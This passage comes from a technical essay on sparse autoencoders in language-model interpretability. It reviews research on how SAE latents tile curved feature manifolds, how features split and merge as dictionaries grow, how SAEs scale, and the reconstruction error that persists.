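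Bhalla and colleagues prove that three conditions are enough for a dictionary to capture a manifold. The dictionary must contain $k$ directions that span the manifold's subspace, the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary must be smaller in absolute value than $1/(2k-1)$, and the reconstruction error on the manifold must be small. The capture is then accurate to within an amount proportional to the reconstruction error. Because the directions overlap so little, there is only one sparse way to write each point on the manifold, and any substantial weight on latents outside the $k$ would add to the reconstruction error.

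The condition on overlap is strict. For a circle, $k$ is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so all directions must be more than 70 degrees apart. For a curve that spans six dimensions, like the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the limit is 1/11. Neighbouring latents among the 24 for hours of the day are only 15 degrees apart, so the theorem doesn't apply to a dictionary that contains them.

The theorem also concerns an ideal encoder, which selects directions one at a time and recalculates what remains after each choice, whereas a trained SAE computes all its latents in a single step. The ideal encoder can use negative values, so it can cover a circle with two directions. A ReLU SAE has no negative values, so it needs opposite pairs of directions to cover a circle centred on the origin. Opposite directions have a cosine of −1, so the theorem does not cover even the exact four-latent solution.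 The result therefore shows that sparse coding and compact capture are compatible, but not that training will produce capture.

### Shattering and dilution

An SAE that doesn't capture a manifold compactly can still tile it, and Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tiling. In shattering, each latent responds to its own region of the manifold with little overlap, as the 24 hour latents do. In dilution, several latents fire at every point, and which ones fire changes gradually along the manifold. No small group of latents accounts for the whole shape, and the total number involved is often about ten times the number of dimensions.

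*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, places dilution between shattering and compact capture. The paper also describes dilution as intermediate when it compares which latents fire together. But in its experiment on synthetic data, shattering appears first as the number of active latents rises, followed by capture and then dilution. The definitions above come from the paper and depend on the size of the group and the overlap within it, regardless of the order used.

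For that experiment, Bhalla and colleagues built activations from known shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They made six versions of each type and placed the 48 shapes at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. To measure how well the SAEs captured each shape, they picked the best few latents for it and checked how well those latents alone reconstructed its contribution.

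Capture was best with about four active latents and got worse with fewer or more. This is a little surprising because the shapes span between two and three dimensions on average, so reconstructing four shapes exactly should take about ten active latents. In a separate analysis of which latents fire together, the clearest groups appeared with roughly 8 to 16 active, which is closer to this estimate. The test is also fairly easy because the 48 shapes need 126 dimensions in total, counting one for a line segment, and would just fit into the space without superposition, although their random placement makes them overlap.

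Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five architectures on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They collected activations for prompts that vary one quantity at a time, such as a temperature, an age, a colour code or a date. Principal component analysis of the raw activations showed smooth, low-dimensional manifolds. The SAEs needed far more latents than these manifolds have dimensions. On average across the manifolds and architectures, adding latents kept improving the reconstruction well past the number that compact capture would require, so they class these SAEs as diluted.

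The individual latents make sense. On the temperature curve, one that Goodfire labels "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end, and one for extreme heat fires at the other. To represent years, most of the SAEs learned some latents that respond to the last digit, and so fire every ten years, and others that respond to the decade. This takes fewer latents than having one per year, but a researcher who found the latent for years ending in 7 would have little reason to suspect that the years lie on a curve.

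Bhalla and colleagues also checked that these shapes affect the output. They computed the average activation for each band of temperatures and moved one prompt's activation in small steps from each average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with a single latent often works badly because it pushes the activation off the curve. That is plausible, but this experiment didn't test steering with single latents, because it moved whole activations along the curve.

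### Why single directions break up a feature

The capture theorem starts from a dictionary that already has the right directions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how many directions an SAE needs when it can't use enough of them at once. Suppose a feature spans $d$ dimensions, its activations have length $t$, and at most $k$ latents may be active for it, with $k$ smaller than $d$. If the error may never exceed $\varepsilon$, they prove that the number of latents $N$ must satisfy

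$$N\ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

The exponent comes from a counting argument. Any $k$ directions span a flat slice of the feature's subspace, and the share of the feature within $\varepsilon$ of that slice is proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. Covering the whole feature therefore takes about $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-k}$ slices, while $N$ directions provide at most about $N^k$ slices. For the circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the largest error requires doubling the number of latents, as in the earlier calculation. For a six-dimensional feature with one active latent, halving the error raises the bound 32-fold. With three active latents, the bound only doubles. With six, six directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction if their coefficients can be negative.

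These exponents don't apply to every curved feature, because the proof requires the feature's activations to fill a whole patch of the sphere in their $d$-dimensional subspace. A circle in two dimensions meets this condition, but a thin curve that twists through six dimensions does not. If one latent is active on each stretch of the curve, the number of latents needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many dimensions the curve passes through. The character-count curve should therefore need far fewer latents than the formula with $d=6$ suggests.

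Dalili and Mahdavi's other main result is that, under a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, adding directions lowers the loss even when the existing ones can already reconstruct the feature perfectly. For example, suppose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an activation lies halfway between them. With the squared error halved, as in their loss, each latent's best value is λ too small, which leaves an error of (λ, λ). If a latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) is added, raising its value by a tiny amount δ reduces the reconstruction term by 1.41λδ and adds only λδ to the penalty, so the loss falls. The "French legal text" latent in the first section lowers the loss for the same reason.

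The proof covers any new direction within the feature's subspace, provided that λ is not too large, activations are spread evenly over the sphere, and the SAE finds the best possible values for its latents. Dalili and Mahdavi point out that the proof doesn't show that TopK training must fragment a feature, since TopK has no such penalty.

Their simulations suggest that TopK fragments features when too few latents can be active. They built activations from four features at a time, drawn from 256 features with between 1 and 16 dimensions. With 64 active latents, or 16 per feature, a TopK SAE used about 2 latents for a one-dimensional feature, 8 for a four-dimensional one and 32 for a sixteen-dimensional one. That is two latents per dimension, as expected if a pair of opposite directions covers each dimension. With 32 active latents, the SAE spread each sixteen-dimensional feature over 647 latents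 and reconstructed only 47 per cent of these features' variance, down from 93 per cent with 64. It still used about 8 latents for each four-dimensional feature. An ordinary SAE can evidently find a fairly compact solution if it has enough active latents, at least on clean synthetic data.

### Making a group of latents the unit

Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), divides the latents into groups, each with several decoder directions. The encoder computes a short vector for every group, keeps the groups with the longest vectors and sets the rest to zero. The sparsity limit applies only to the number of active groups, so an active group can use all its directions. A separate penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than necessary. They prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere and with one active group, every optimal solution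 puts the whole feature into one group. They have no equivalent proof for activations that mix several features.

They compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 small. (A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.) Each dictionary had 24,576 decoder directions, with about 120 active at once. SASA arranged them in 4,096 groups of six and kept 20 groups active at a time. The table includes two measures of absorption, which is the failure of a general latent to fire where a more specific one fires instead.

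| Measure on GPT-2 small | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption for first letters of words (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption for ten concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in naming the family member, from at most six directions | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of text descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

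The concept families are sets such as weekdays, countries and colours. The most relevant test is naming the member, because it checks whether the unit that detects weekdays also shows which day it is, and both methods get the same number of directions. The absorption comparison for families is less even, since it counts a SASA group of six directions as one unit but each ordinary latent separately. Results also vary with the settings. With 60 active directions instead of 120, BatchTopK had slightly less absorption for first letters than SASA.

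In Mistral 7B, the average activations for the twelve months form a complete ring, in calendar order, within a single group. On prompts that called for a month name, removing the group's subspace from the activation cut the probability of one from 86 to 41 per cent. The group is therefore involved in predicting months, but other parts of the activation must carry some of the same information.

Groups still need to be interpreted. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi say that they often identify such regions by hand. The penalty on dimensions is also imprecise. In a simulation, groups that matched one-dimensional features still used about four. The lower score for text descriptions fits the clock example, because one sentence can describe a narrow latent more easily than a group that covers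 every month.

### The shapes that each encoder can pick out

Grouping changes the decoder's units, but the encoder also limits where a latent can fire. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each SAE architecture suits concepts of a particular shape. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can single out a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latent activations, so each latent fires in a wedge-shaped region. This works best for concepts that lie at different angles from the origin.

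Hindupur and colleagues demonstrate a failure with clusters of points in two dimensions, where each cluster stands for a concept. A straight line can cut off a cluster far from the origin. For one nearer the origin, any half-plane that contains it also takes in part of another cluster. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if the latent fires on all of a concept and nothing else. For a distant cluster, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1. For a near one, they never scored above 0.5. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, which isn't enough to reveal a failure like this, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*

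Their remedy is an SAE called SpaDE, which gives each latent a landmark, a point in activation space, and measures the squared distance from the activation to every landmark. A function called sparsemax turns these distances into weights that add up to 1, with zeros for landmarks that are too far away. If the squared distances are 0.1, 0.3 and 2, and the scale factor is 1, the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Each latent can therefore respond to a compact region anywhere in the space, and the number of active latents can vary between inputs. The best SpaDE latents scored 1 on both the near and the distant cluster. On activations from DINOv2, a vision model, SpaDE also had the most selective latents across ten image classes, with perfect scores for a few, such as French horns and gas pumps.

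SpaDE produces better tiles but does not show the manifold as a whole. Hindupur and colleagues warn that its latents can become too specialised, and they mostly study concepts that exclude one another. Bhalla and colleagues prove that landmarks work poorly when several manifolds are present at once, because each landmark sits at a particular combination, such as a Monday in January, rather than on the weekday or month manifold alone. Seven weekdays and twelve months would need up to 84 landmarks instead of 19 separate directions, and no subset of the landmarks would isolate the weekdays. On Llama's activations, SpaDE reconstructed about 62 per cent of the variance, compared with about 84 per cent or more for the five ordinary architectures.

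### Whether the fault lies in reading latents one at a time

Bhalla and colleagues defend SAEs by arguing that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. The latents together still capture the curve, and researchers miss it only when they examine latents one at a time. As evidence, they compared SAEs with different architectures. The decoder directions matched poorly between SAEs, but the latents' values on activations from a given manifold described very similar shapes. Dictionaries could therefore disagree partly because they tile the same curve differently.

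To find the groups without knowing the manifolds in advance, Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They set $s_i=1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i=-1$ if it isn't, and fit

$$p(\mathbf{s})\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a latent fires, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how two latents depend on each other after controlling for all other latents. Latents that capture a manifold together have positive couplings because they fire together, while latents that shatter it have negative couplings because each fires only in its own region. A diluted manifold gives a mixture of both. An algorithm then groups latents with strong couplings of either sign, and the researchers check whether each group's values have a low-dimensional shape.

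In Llama, this procedure found groups for temperature, colours and political bias that matched known manifolds. It also found a new one, which tracks uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. In a smaller comparison, couplings separated latents for colours, days and temperature more cleanly than the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. That comparison used only nine latents, and Engels and colleagues found their circles with cosine similarity, so it doesn't show that cosine similarity is generally a poor way to group latents.

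Ordinary latents do contain much of the missing information, as the defence says. In Dalili and Mahdavi's test on GPT-2, allowing 24 latents per family instead of six raised BatchTopK's accuracy in naming the member from 69 to 87 per cent. SASA achieved about the same accuracy with a single group of six directions. But any good reconstruction preserves geometry, and the original activations preserve it perfectly. People train SAEs to make activations easier to understand, so an SAE has to be judged on whether its latents make the shape easier to find.

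The results on that test are mixed. The ten latents for character counts helped Gurnee and colleagues find a curve they had struggled to find without them. Dilution makes such discoveries harder because mixed couplings give no clear boundary around a group of latents. Reading latents together also can't fix every failure. In Hindupur and colleagues' two-dimensional experiment, comparing inputs by all their ReLU latents at once still grouped three separate concepts together.

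Much of the problem therefore comes from how SAEs are built and trained. The loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, but not keeping the pieces of a manifold together. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe grouping latents after training as a workaround until researchers have methods for finding geometric objects directly.

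## What a larger dictionary adds, splits and merges

If the set of SAE latents stopped changing above some dictionary size, researchers could find canonical units by training larger and larger SAEs until they reached that size.

### From one base64 latent to many

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in their one-layer model. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

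The three latents respond to different kinds of base64, although they looked like a mistake at first because they all fire on base64 and promote plausible base64 tokens. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The digit latent hardly promotes further digits, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit is a sign that something else comes next. The third fires on base64 that encodes readable text. The researchers had not been looking for this distinction, and understood the latent only after noticing that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces.

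Splitting can also make the words a latent promotes more specific. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose promoted words like "denominator" and "remainder", while in a larger one, a latent for "the" in writing about machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier".

Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about "true features" would explain all this. If a small dictionary has one broad latent for each tight cluster of similar features, a larger one should divide the same clusters more finely without covering new ones, and splitting should stop once every feature has its own latent.

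But in their own results, latents merged as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so the relationships between them did not form a simple tree. They also pointed out that a continuous feature manifold might not have a unique description as a finite number of one-dimensional features, which could explain why latents kept splitting.

Templeton and colleagues then found that larger dictionaries do cover more concepts. In their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, rarer concepts needed a larger dictionary to get their own latents. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of the London boroughs, although the model could list them all. Dead latents may partly explain such gaps, since multiplying the dictionary size by 32 gave only about 11 times as many live latents.

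### Moving latents between dictionaries

To separate new information from finer descriptions of old information, Leask and colleagues invented SAE stitching. They build a hybrid from a set $L_0$ of latents in one SAE and a set $L_1$ in another, and measure how well it reconstructs activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=w\,\mathbf{b}_0+(1-w)\,\mathbf{b}_1+\sum_{i\in L_0}f_{0,i}(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_{0,i}+\sum_{j\in L_1}f_{1,j}(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_{1,j}$$

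Each $f$ is a latent's value, each $\mathbf{d}$ is its decoder direction, and $\mathbf{b}_0$ and $\mathbf{b}_1$ are the biases of the two decoders. The weight $w$ is the share of the hybrid's latents that come from the first SAE, and its value makes little difference in practice because the biases are nearly identical.

The French contract from the first section, whose activation is (4, 3, 0), shows how the test works. Suppose a small SAE has a latent for legal language but none for French, so it returns (4, 0, 0), with a squared error of 9. Adding a French latent from a larger SAE changes the reconstruction to (4, 3, 0) and reduces the error to zero. Adding the larger SAE's legal latent instead includes the legal part twice, so the reconstruction becomes (8, 0, 0) and the error rises to 25. Leask and colleagues call latents like the French one novel latents and latents like the larger SAE's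 legal one reconstruction latents, which have to replace their counterparts in the small SAE.

Trying every combination of latents would take far too much computation, so they use a shortcut based on the decoder directions. Latent $i$ of the larger SAE counts as novel if

$$\max_j\;\cos(\mathbf{d}_{1,i},\mathbf{d}_{0,j})<\theta$$

that is, if even its closest match in the smaller SAE is not very close. They chose the threshold θ by looking at which additions lowered the error and which raised it. It came out at 0.7 for GPT-2 small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's open models.

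For GPT-2 they trained eight SAEs on the same layer with the same sparsity penalty, doubling the dictionary size each time.

| Dictionary size | L0 | Mean squared error | Fall in error from previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
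| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

Of the 1,536 latents in the second SAE, 657 (43 per cent) had no close match in the first. Retraining alone would produce far fewer, since only about 6 per cent of latents lacked a close match between SAEs of equal size. Adding the unmatched latents to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10 per cent, a little over half of the 18 per cent gap between the two SAEs.

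One of the 657 latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than when it isn't, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was reconstructing those activations badly rather than representing "make sure" in broader terms.

For the remaining latents, Leask and colleagues linked every pair across the two SAEs with cosine similarity above the threshold, then swapped each connected group as a whole. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups, they could turn one SAE into the next in small steps, from 768 latents up to 12,288. Additions raised L0 and swaps usually lowered it. The error fell on average in both stages, but they note in an appendix that swaps generally increased it, so a minority of swaps may account for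 the average decrease in that stage. The same procedure worked between two SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

The novel latents are evidence against completeness, and against the idea that a small dictionary is just a coarser version of a large one. But each comparison shows only that the smaller of the two dictionaries is incomplete. In the table, the gain from each doubling of dictionary size shrinks from 18 to 6 per cent, and the experiment doesn't rule out a complete dictionary at some much larger size.

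Some of the reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller SAE at once. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and describe a blue square with two latents. A larger one might have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and describe the same square with only one. The sparsity objective rewards using fewer latents.

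The cosine threshold probably misses some compositions of this kind, so the count of 657 may include some of them. An equal blend of two orthogonal directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just above the cut-off for GPT-2. An equal blend of three has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so the rule would class it as novel even if it contained nothing new.

### Taking latents apart with a second SAE

If the latents of a large SAE are compositions, it should be possible to decompose them. Leask and colleagues tried this with what they call a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a language model's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and was trained to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions in their second-largest GPT-2 dictionary from an average of about four meta-latents.

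The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, whose meta-latents respond to scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R, among others. A latent for the Android operating system has meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

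To check that these examples were typical, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 randomly sampled latents, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The test isn't very demanding, because the four wrong options were random latents, so identifying the general topic would often be enough.

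The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. So "scientist" and "German" in the Einstein example are close to latents that a small SAE learns directly from GPT-2's activations.

This is evidence against the requirement that canonical units be atomic, though its strength is debatable. The meta-SAE explains only 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent isn't simply the sum of directions for "scientist", "German" and "celebrity". The unexplained variance could be noise, or it could be whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, such as Max Planck.

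Related features would also share components if their directions overlapped, as in Mendel's maps and the co-occurrence theories. A model could have a real feature for Einstein that lies near its features for physics and Germany. The meta-SAE would still break that feature's direction into parts, and the experiment can't distinguish this case from one where the model represents Einstein by combining the parts. The meta-latents may not be atomic either. "Space and astronomy", for example, would presumably split in a larger meta-SAE.

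Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no SAEs near the size of Templeton and colleagues' largest. They are also unsure whether canonical units exist, and their methods don't identify such units or the right dictionary size for a task. I find their doubts convincing for the sizes they tested, because a small dictionary leaves things out and a large one includes latents with recognisable parts.

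### How latents can pile up on common features

Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary is about 340 times the size of Leask and colleagues' largest. At that scale, it matters a great deal whether extra latents go to undiscovered features or to finer tilings of familiar ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies this question with a model borrowed from research on how neural networks improve with size. The model treats training an SAE as dividing a fixed number of latents among features.

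Suppose that feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, that each latent responds to only one feature, and that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces. The expected loss is then a sum over features:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=N$$

Here $N$ is the dictionary size, $n_i$ is the number of latents for feature $i$, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature when it is present. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption and overlapping features violate these assumptions in real SAEs.

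Suppose the frequency of the $i$th most common feature follows a power law, $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If every feature is simply on or off, one latent is enough for each, so the best SAE with $N$ latents has one for each of the $N$ most common features. An SAE with ten times as many latents represents ten times as many features, added in order of frequency, which fits what Templeton and colleagues saw.

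A feature manifold is different because extra latents can keep improving its reconstruction, as in the circle calculation. Suppose the loss on every feature falls as $L(n)=n^{-\beta}$, where a small $\beta$ means slow but long-lasting improvement. In the best allocation, one more latent must be worth the same wherever it goes, since otherwise moving a latent would lower the loss. An extra latent for feature $i$ is worth $\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. Setting this equal across features gives

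$$n_i\propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}\propto i^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

We can write this as $n_i=\kappa\,i^{-\gamma}$. The SAE has latents for features up to about the $i$ at which $n_i$ falls to 1, so it finds $D=\kappa^{1/\gamma}$ features. The total number of latents is $N=\kappa\sum_{i\le D}i^{-\gamma}$, and how $D$ grows with $N$ depends on whether $\beta$ is smaller or larger than $\alpha$.

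If $\beta<\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is greater than 1 and the sum approaches a constant. This makes $\kappa$ proportional to $N$, so

$$D\propto N^{1/\gamma}=N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

The exponent is less than 1, so the number of features grows more slowly than the dictionary. If $\beta>\alpha$, the sum grows as $D^{1-\gamma}$. Since $\kappa=D^\gamma$, the dictionary size $N$ is then proportional to the number of discovered features $D$.

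With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73. A dictionary with ten times as many latents therefore represents about 5.4 times as many features, and one with a thousand times as many latents represents about 158 times as many. If the dictionary is very large, about 30 per cent of its latents go to the most common feature. Each extra latent for that feature reduces the loss only slightly, but it does so very often. A latent for a rare feature would reduce the loss a lot, but only on the few inputs where the feature is present.

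A single manifold is enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature is a manifold with slowly falling loss and all the others are on-off features with $\alpha=0.5$. With $\beta$ well below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents tiled the manifold.

The loss falls along a power law in both regimes, as $N^{-\alpha}$ when feature discovery keeps pace with dictionary size and as $N^{-\beta}$ when it doesn't. A smooth scaling curve therefore isn't evidence that an SAE is finding new features, since it could equally come from the SAE tiling its existing features more finely.

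### Whether real dictionaries grow this way

Experiments by Michaud and colleagues support this worry. They trained small SAEs on one artificial manifold at a time to test how its shape affects the loss. On a circle, dozens of latents kept lowering the loss. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and $\beta$ was only about 0.05.

However, all the points on a hollow sphere have the same length, while in real activations the length usually varies with how strongly a feature is present. When the researchers let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss of both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had learned a pair of opposite directions for each dimension. Michaud and colleagues call this result probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling.

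Real SAEs seem to lie in between. The dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama often involves about ten latents per dimension, more than two but far fewer than the millions in the simulation.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of dense tiling in Gemma Scope. If thousands of latents covered a low-dimensional manifold, many decoder directions should have a neighbour pointing almost the same way. They found no large group of such latents. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. When they examined these latents in one SAE, every such neighbour was dead, so the pairs weren't dividing up a manifold. In an SAE for Inception-v1, an older vision model, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours, though these could be duplicates.

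Estimating $\alpha$ is harder. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire and found that firing frequency falls as a power of rank, with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57. They interpreted these as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the exponent is −(1+α), so the measurements would make $\alpha$ negative, at −0.26 and −0.43. Those values would be outside the regime where latents pile up, but they probably aren't reliable estimates of $\alpha$, because splitting, composition and absorption all change how often latents fire.

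Their other estimate, which they call highly speculative, assumes that features are the units behind the scaling laws of language models themselves. Published exponents for those laws would put $\alpha$ at 0.07 or 0.34. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, the value from the hollow spheres, a tenfold larger dictionary would find 9.6 times as many features if $\alpha$ is 0.07, and 6.1 times as many if it is 0.34. Nobody has measured $\alpha$, so the same mechanism could be a minor inefficiency or a serious one.

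Michaud and colleagues say they don't know which regime real SAEs are in, because they don't know the true frequencies of features or the shapes of real manifolds. Their model shows how enlarging a dictionary could go wrong. The evidence so far suggests that SAEs waste some latents on manifolds, but it doesn't show the extreme case.

### The error that remains

Whatever the extra latents do, they should at least reduce the reconstruction error, and if the dictionary were approaching completeness the error should head towards zero. Gao and colleagues found that it doesn't seem to. For SAEs on GPT-4 with $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active, the error fits

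$$L(n,k)=e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k}+e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

An error of 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation. A larger dictionary reduces the first term but not the second, which contains no $n$. Putting numbers into the formula gives the following errors.

| Latents | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
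| 1.07 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With 32 active latents, about a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became. The last two rows are extrapolations, though, and the floor can't hold at every dictionary size. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active at a time, by packing latents densely into the whole space. Such a dictionary would have no structure and explain nothing. The floor therefore applies to dictionaries of the sizes that people can train. Even reaching zero error wouldn't prove that an SAE had found canonical units.

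Gao and colleagues hadn't expected reconstruction error to have a floor. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features, or in the extreme case noise. They also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error, and that for these models the error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error left after reconstruction, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted the SAE's reconstruction from each activation to get the error, then trained a linear map to predict the error from the original activation. The map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, so the error is not patternless. Only a small part of this predictability comes from reconstructions that are too small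 in magnitude.

Engels and colleagues divided SAE error into a part that a linear map can predict from the input activations (linear error) and a part that it can't (nonlinear error). The linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, and they think it includes features that the SAE hasn't learned yet. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across SAEs of very different sizes with the same L0. In other layers it fell slightly. If the middle-layer pattern holds at larger sizes, adding latents will eventually stop helping because the remaining error will be error that they can't reduce.

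The researchers trained one new SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error to check whether the two differ. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, so the nonlinear error may still contain some ordinary features. Each type of error worsened Gemma's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

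A weak encoder doesn't explain the nonlinear error either. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for a better combination of latents on each input. Total error fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear part barely changed. They had more success predicting the nonlinear part from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the network, although most of the total error remained unexplained.

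If a small SAE reconstructs a token badly, a larger one usually does too. This would be hard to explain if each SAE filled in a random selection of missing features. It suggests that some activations are difficult for the method itself.

Michaud and colleagues' model may explain why some of the error persists, since an SAE that keeps tiling common manifolds will leave out rare features. It can't explain all of the error, because features the SAE hasn't learned should mostly show up as linear error. More recent architectures haven't eliminated the error. The five ordinary architectures that Bhalla and colleagues tested on Llama left up to about 16 per cent of the variance unexplained.

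### Choosing a dictionary size for the task

SAEs of different sizes may still be useful, as maps of different scales are. Bricken and colleagues suggested this when they first described splitting, and allowed that there may be no "correct number of features" to find. The one base64 latent in the small dictionary is enough for someone who wants to know whether a model recognises base64, but explaining why the model expects a letter after a digit requires the finer latents.

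Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying several dictionary sizes on the task at hand. They trained simple classifiers on the value of one latent at a time, for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a product review, and found that the best size varied across eight datasets. In another test, they removed the latents most relevant to one concept and checked whether this damaged a classifier for that concept while leaving classifiers for other concepts intact. Larger dictionaries generally did worse on this test, though not with every increase in size.

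Gao and colleagues got more encouraging results for larger dictionaries. For each of 61 classification tasks, they found the single latent that best predicted the answer. In GPT-2 small, these predictions generally improved as the dictionary grew. Latents in larger dictionaries were also easier to explain with simple token patterns, and removing one affected the model's predictions for fewer possible next tokens. A larger dictionary is therefore better for some purposes but not others, and an average over many tasks can hide the exceptions.

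The reply is a good defence of SAEs as tools, but accepting it means giving up the hope that one dictionary would list the model's own units. Failing to find a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that concept, since a larger dictionary might have one. Likewise, if removing a latent has no effect, removing a narrower or broader latent from another dictionary still might.

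Choosing a dictionary size by results also requires a way to measure them. This is easy for a classifier, where one can count correct answers. Lamsiyah and colleagues think SAEs have a stronger case in open-ended discovery, but results there are much harder to measure, because a researcher who doesn't know what is in the model can't check how much of it a dictionary has missed.

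## Why the sparsity objective departs from the true features

Curved features cause some of the trouble with larger dictionaries, but SAEs would have problems even without them. If every feature were a single direction and each activation were the sum of a few features, a dictionary with exactly one latent per feature could still have a higher loss than one that mixes features.

### Merging features that occur together

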